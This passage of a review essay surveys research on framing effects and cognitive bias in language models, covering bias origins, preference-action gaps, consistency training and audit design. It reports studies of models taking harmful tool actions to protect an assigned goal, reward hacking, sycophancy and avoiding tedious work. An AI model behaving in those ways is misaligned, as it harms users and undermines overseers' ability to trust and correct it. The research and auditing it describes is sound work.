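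In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two open base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on two sets of example instructions each, the model's own and the other model's. They repeated each combination with three random seeds and scored the resulting models from −1 to 1 on 32 cognitive biases, including framing. Models with the same base had more similar patterns of bias than models fine-tuned on the same instructions, and the same was true of fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

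This slightly favours pretraining as the main source. On a measure of how cleanly the models fall into groups, where 1 is perfect separation and 0 means the groups overlap, grouping by base model scored 0.10 and grouping by instructions scored 0.03. The original OLMo base model also scored almost exactly zero on three biases that Itzhak and colleagues examined closely, and fine-tuning moved those scores to between −0.32 and 0.53. They attribute this to a latent bias that pretraining creates and fine-tuning brings out. However, the two base models differ in size and architecture as well as training text, and a pattern across 32 biases may not hold for framing in particular.

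By contrast, the abstract of Cheung and colleagues' preprint, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, reports that the biases toward inaction and toward answering "no" probably come from fine-tuning, based on a comparison of models with and without it. Both results could be right, since a model might take its broad pattern of biases from pretraining and pick up a preference for cautious-sounding answers during fine-tuning.

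The best evidence that post-training can create an unwanted sensitivity came in October. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, first fine-tuned a small Qwen base model on 10,000 conversations that never mention a person. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a second model scores sampled replies and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in a person's race or gender, which was irrelevant to the request. Over 1,000 training steps, the replies became more helpful but also increasingly different between the two versions of a prompt.

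Demir and colleagues traced part of this to the scoring model, which gave identical replies higher scores when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. When they changed how the scores worked, the gaps grew more slowly, which supports the idea that the reward contributed. The comparison rather flatters the starting model, though. They describe it as "invariant and unhelpful", and a model that gives little help to anyone has little room to treat people differently.

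A model may also pick up biases by reading about them. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and a Qwen model about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In one version, people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, which doesn't show that they like Tenits better, since 12 is the larger amount. The models still favoured Tenits in their own choices. Yechiam and Tarabeih call this faulty mimicry, but the prompt also said that people "tend to treat them differently", so a reader might reasonably assume the example was mentioned because people prefer Tenits.

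In another experiment, Yechiam and Tarabeih gave the models abstracts of research on *loss aversion*, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The more loss aversion the abstract reported, the more the models showed, even though the abstract described it as a bias. Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that papers about biases could become self-fulfilling prophecies. But the prompt instructed the models to use only the information provided, so copying the abstract was close to following instructions. Text in a prompt also may not have the same effect as text in the training data.

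Experiments on a model's internal activity can show how a cue affects the answer. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) used *activation patching*, which copies the internal state from one prompt into the processing of another. They recorded Gemma 2 2B's internal state on plain multiple-choice questions, then copied it into the model's processing of the same questions with a hint toward a wrong answer. The model resisted the hint 86% of the time with patching at every layer, 65% with patching at one middle layer and 49% without patching. Patching every layer comes close to deleting the hint, so the single-layer result is better evidence of where the hint's influence travels. Like Armstrong's study of earlier answers, this experiment shows how the finished network produces an effect, but not which training data led it to do so.

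### Do a model's answers predict what it does?

A framing effect on a model's survey answers matters more if it carries over to the model's actions. Economists distinguish *stated preferences*, which people report, from *revealed preferences*, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the general principles they endorse with their decisions in concrete scenarios. Those decisions are still answers to questions, so other researchers have attached consequences to the models' choices.

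*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. Seven models chose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries. A single ranking per topic predicted 94% of their remaining choices, so the stated preferences were orderly. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The prompt named an outcome that a sponsor would fund if the entry won. The model had ranked this outcome either high or low.

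| What differed between the two prompts | How often judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51% |
| Urged to do well, or not | 77% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 61% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 41% |

The 95% interval for the first row runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any average effect of the models' own preferences is small. The other rows show that the quality of the work could change and that the judges could detect the change. A model may do its best whatever the prize, which is what most users would want. The experiment is good evidence that a ranking of outcomes doesn't motivate a model as a prize might motivate a person, but it doesn't show whether the ranking guides decisions about those outcomes.

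Some preferences persist when a model has to perform the tasks it chooses. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) tested twenty models this way. The models tended to avoid making ethical judgments and product recommendations, and they chose the short version of a task more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative.

Researchers may also infer different preferences from simple questions than from games with other players. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' answers to the questions gave more weight to their partner's payoff and the environment than their choices in the games did.

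The most detailed study of the step from answer to action is Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*. They gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct 252 conflicts in which it could keep its assigned goal only by doing something harmful. The model first chose an option with a single letter and then acted by calling a software tool. It took the harmful action 98.1% of the time after a harmful choice and 3.4% of the time after a refusal. If $w$ is the probability of the harmful choice, the probability of the harmful action is

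$$0.034 + (0.981 - 0.034)\,w.$$

A 20-point framing effect on the model's choice would therefore become an effect of about 19 points on its action. But this holds only when the model has just stated its choice in the same conversation, so the experiment mainly shows that the model's actions match the choices it has just stated.

Jaipersaud and Creager gave the model 94 of the conflicts as short stories, asked for one response to each, and found that its choices depended heavily on the response format. When the model had to pick a label, it gave the harmful option 37.5% of the probability. It chose that option in 47.8% of replies when it described its next action in a sentence, and in 73.8% when it had to call a tool. An auditor who tested only the labels would have underestimated the rate of harmful tool calls by about half.

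In a simulated mailbox, where the model had to find the relevant facts for itself, the rate of harmful actions fell to 2.8%, but in 84% of runs the model neither took the harmful action nor refused it. Among the runs that reached a decision, roughly one in six was harmful. These figures come from a single model that is well behind current ones, so the pattern is more useful than the rates. To learn whether framing affects a model's behavior, an auditor should put both wordings into the task itself and count unfinished runs separately from refusals.

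### Consistently wrong, or consistent from memory

A model that answers "no opinion" to everything has a flip rate of zero, and so does one that gives the same bad advice under every wording. The flip rate can't detect either problem, so an audit also needs some items with known answers and some pairs on which the answer ought to change.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe both kinds of pair in mathematical terms. Let $f(x)$ be the model's answer to prompt $x$, and let $g$ be a change to the prompt. *Invariance* means that the answer stays the same:

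$$f(g(x)) = f(x).$$

*Equivariance* means that the answer changes in a matching way $g'$:

$$f(g(x)) = g'(f(x)).$$

A model's answer should stay the same when "200 will be saved and 400 will not be saved" is replaced with "400 will die and 200 will not die" (invariance). If the question asks whether a claim is false instead of whether it is true, a "yes" should become a "no" (equivariance).

An auditor can test for memorised answers to famous items, such as the disease problem, by changing the story and the numbers, keeping the structure, and checking whether the model is still consistent. The auditor can also raise the sure option from 200 people saved to 500 while leaving the gamble the same. If the model still calls the programmes equivalent, it is repeating a memorised answer.

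### Training a model to be consistent

*Consistency training* teaches a model to respond alike to prompts that differ only in something irrelevant. Irpan and colleagues compared two versions, both of which pair a clean prompt with a copy that contains a misleading cue, such as a user's preference for a wrong answer. In one version, the model answers the clean prompt and then learns to give the same answer to the other. The alternative works on the model's internal state by minimising

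$$\lVert h(\text{prompt with cue}) - h(\text{clean prompt}) \rVert^2,$$

where $h$ is the state while the model reads the text that both prompts share. Both methods reduced sycophancy in Gemini 2.5 Flash and four smaller Gemma models, without making them worse at ordinary exam questions. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extends the approach to other parts of the network, including the attention mechanism, which controls how much each token draws on the others.

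These methods assume that the model behaves well on the clean prompt. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when it doesn't by teaching seven open models bad habits and then applying seven kinds of consistency training. Training on internal states cut *reward hacking* (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) by 55 percentage points on average but raised sycophancy by 19 points. Africa and Mani attribute the difference from Irpan and colleagues' result to their own starting models, which were often sycophantic even on clean prompts and so learned from bad examples. Ordinary post-training seems to have given the Llama models some protection, since consistency training raised sycophancy by 20 points on average in the base versions but left it unchanged in the post-trained ones.

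Framing makes it harder to train a model for consistency, because often neither wording is a neutral baseline. If a model would "not allow" an activity but wouldn't "forbid" it either, a developer who trains the two answers to agree has to decide which is right. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) avoids this choice by using a majority vote across several wordings, but the result then depends on which wordings the developer included. Pres and colleagues recommend keeping a separate term for accuracy in the training objective, so that a model can't succeed by being consistently wrong. That helps with questions of fact, but a moral dilemma may have no agreed answer against which to measure accuracy.

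Demir and colleagues don't need a clean prompt, because they compare the two versions with each other. Their simplest version of this idea penalises the difference between the average scores, $\mu$ and $\mu'$, of the replies to the two prompts:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu - \mu')^2.$$

However, the scoring model may give higher scores under one prompt than under the other, whatever the reply. Their best method therefore scores both sets of replies under the same prompt. For a prompt about a woman, it takes the replies written for the man, changes "he" to "she" and so on, and compares their scores with those of the replies written for the woman. Any remaining gap in scores comes from the replies.

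Three judge models rated this method highest for treating the two versions alike, and it kept most of the gain in helpfulness. The four methods Demir and colleagues tried slowed the growth of the gaps, but none made the model as even-handed as it was originally. A stricter method, which trains the model to give each next token the same probability under both prompts, did well on multiple-choice tests of fairness but much worse on open replies. The model's two replies began alike but became less so as they grew longer.

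*DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) changes how a model answers without changing its weights. The model gives a first answer, rewrites the question in the opposite frame (for example, from "Who is more rational?" to "Who is more emotional?"), writes a short guideline for answering both fairly, and then revises its answer. This takes four calls instead of one. Across eight small models on BBQ, a benchmark of social stereotypes, the method reduced stereotyped answers by 93% on average and the difference between positive and negative questions by 92%.

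Results varied a good deal around the average. In Llama 3.1 8B, the difference between frames fell from 12.3 to 0.2 on questions about disability but only from 3.9 to 2.5 on questions about gender. Asking that model to revise its answer, with no second frame, was alone enough to reduce the disability figure to 2.1. The test also suits the method because the correct answer to every BBQ question used is "Unknown", so a model that becomes more cautious will score better on both frames even if its views of the people concerned are no more consistent. Lim and colleagues also compare only the average bias in each frame, so flips in opposite directions can cancel out.

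### What not to train away

Once a developer trains a model on an audit's pairs, the model's results on those pairs no longer support claims about other questions. The auditor chose the pairs to represent a larger set, and training has made them unlike the rest. Suppose the flip rate falls from 20% to 2% on the audit's published pairs but only from 20% to 17% on new ones. Someone who saw only the results on the published pairs would think the problem was nearly solved.

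Training on some wordings can make a model more consistent on others. *Flip-Flop Consistency* improved agreement on prompt formats held out of training. But a new layout for a familiar task is an easy test, and the strict method in Demir and colleagues' study shows that a model can pass multiple-choice tests and still treat people differently when it writes freely. An auditor should therefore keep some pairs secret, write new ones for each round, and include kinds of framing and reply formats that the developer is unlikely to have trained on.

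Some sensitivity to wording is also worth keeping. Demir and colleagues sorted their pairs into those where a person's race or gender should make no difference to the reply, those where a good reply must take it into account, and those where either approach is acceptable. They applied their methods only to the first group, and replies in the second group didn't get worse. They acknowledge that the labels are contestable, and decided not to publish the split as ground truth.

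*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* suggests judging each bias by how well it works in practice, since people rely on mental shortcuts that often work. For framing, that would mean checking whether the wording carries real information where the model will be used. A medical assistant that reads doctors' notes should probably still respond to whether a doctor wrote "85% survive" or "15% die". A system that compares treatments using figures from a database should ignore the wording if it comes from a template. Training both systems to ignore framing would make the medical assistant worse at interpreting what doctors mean.
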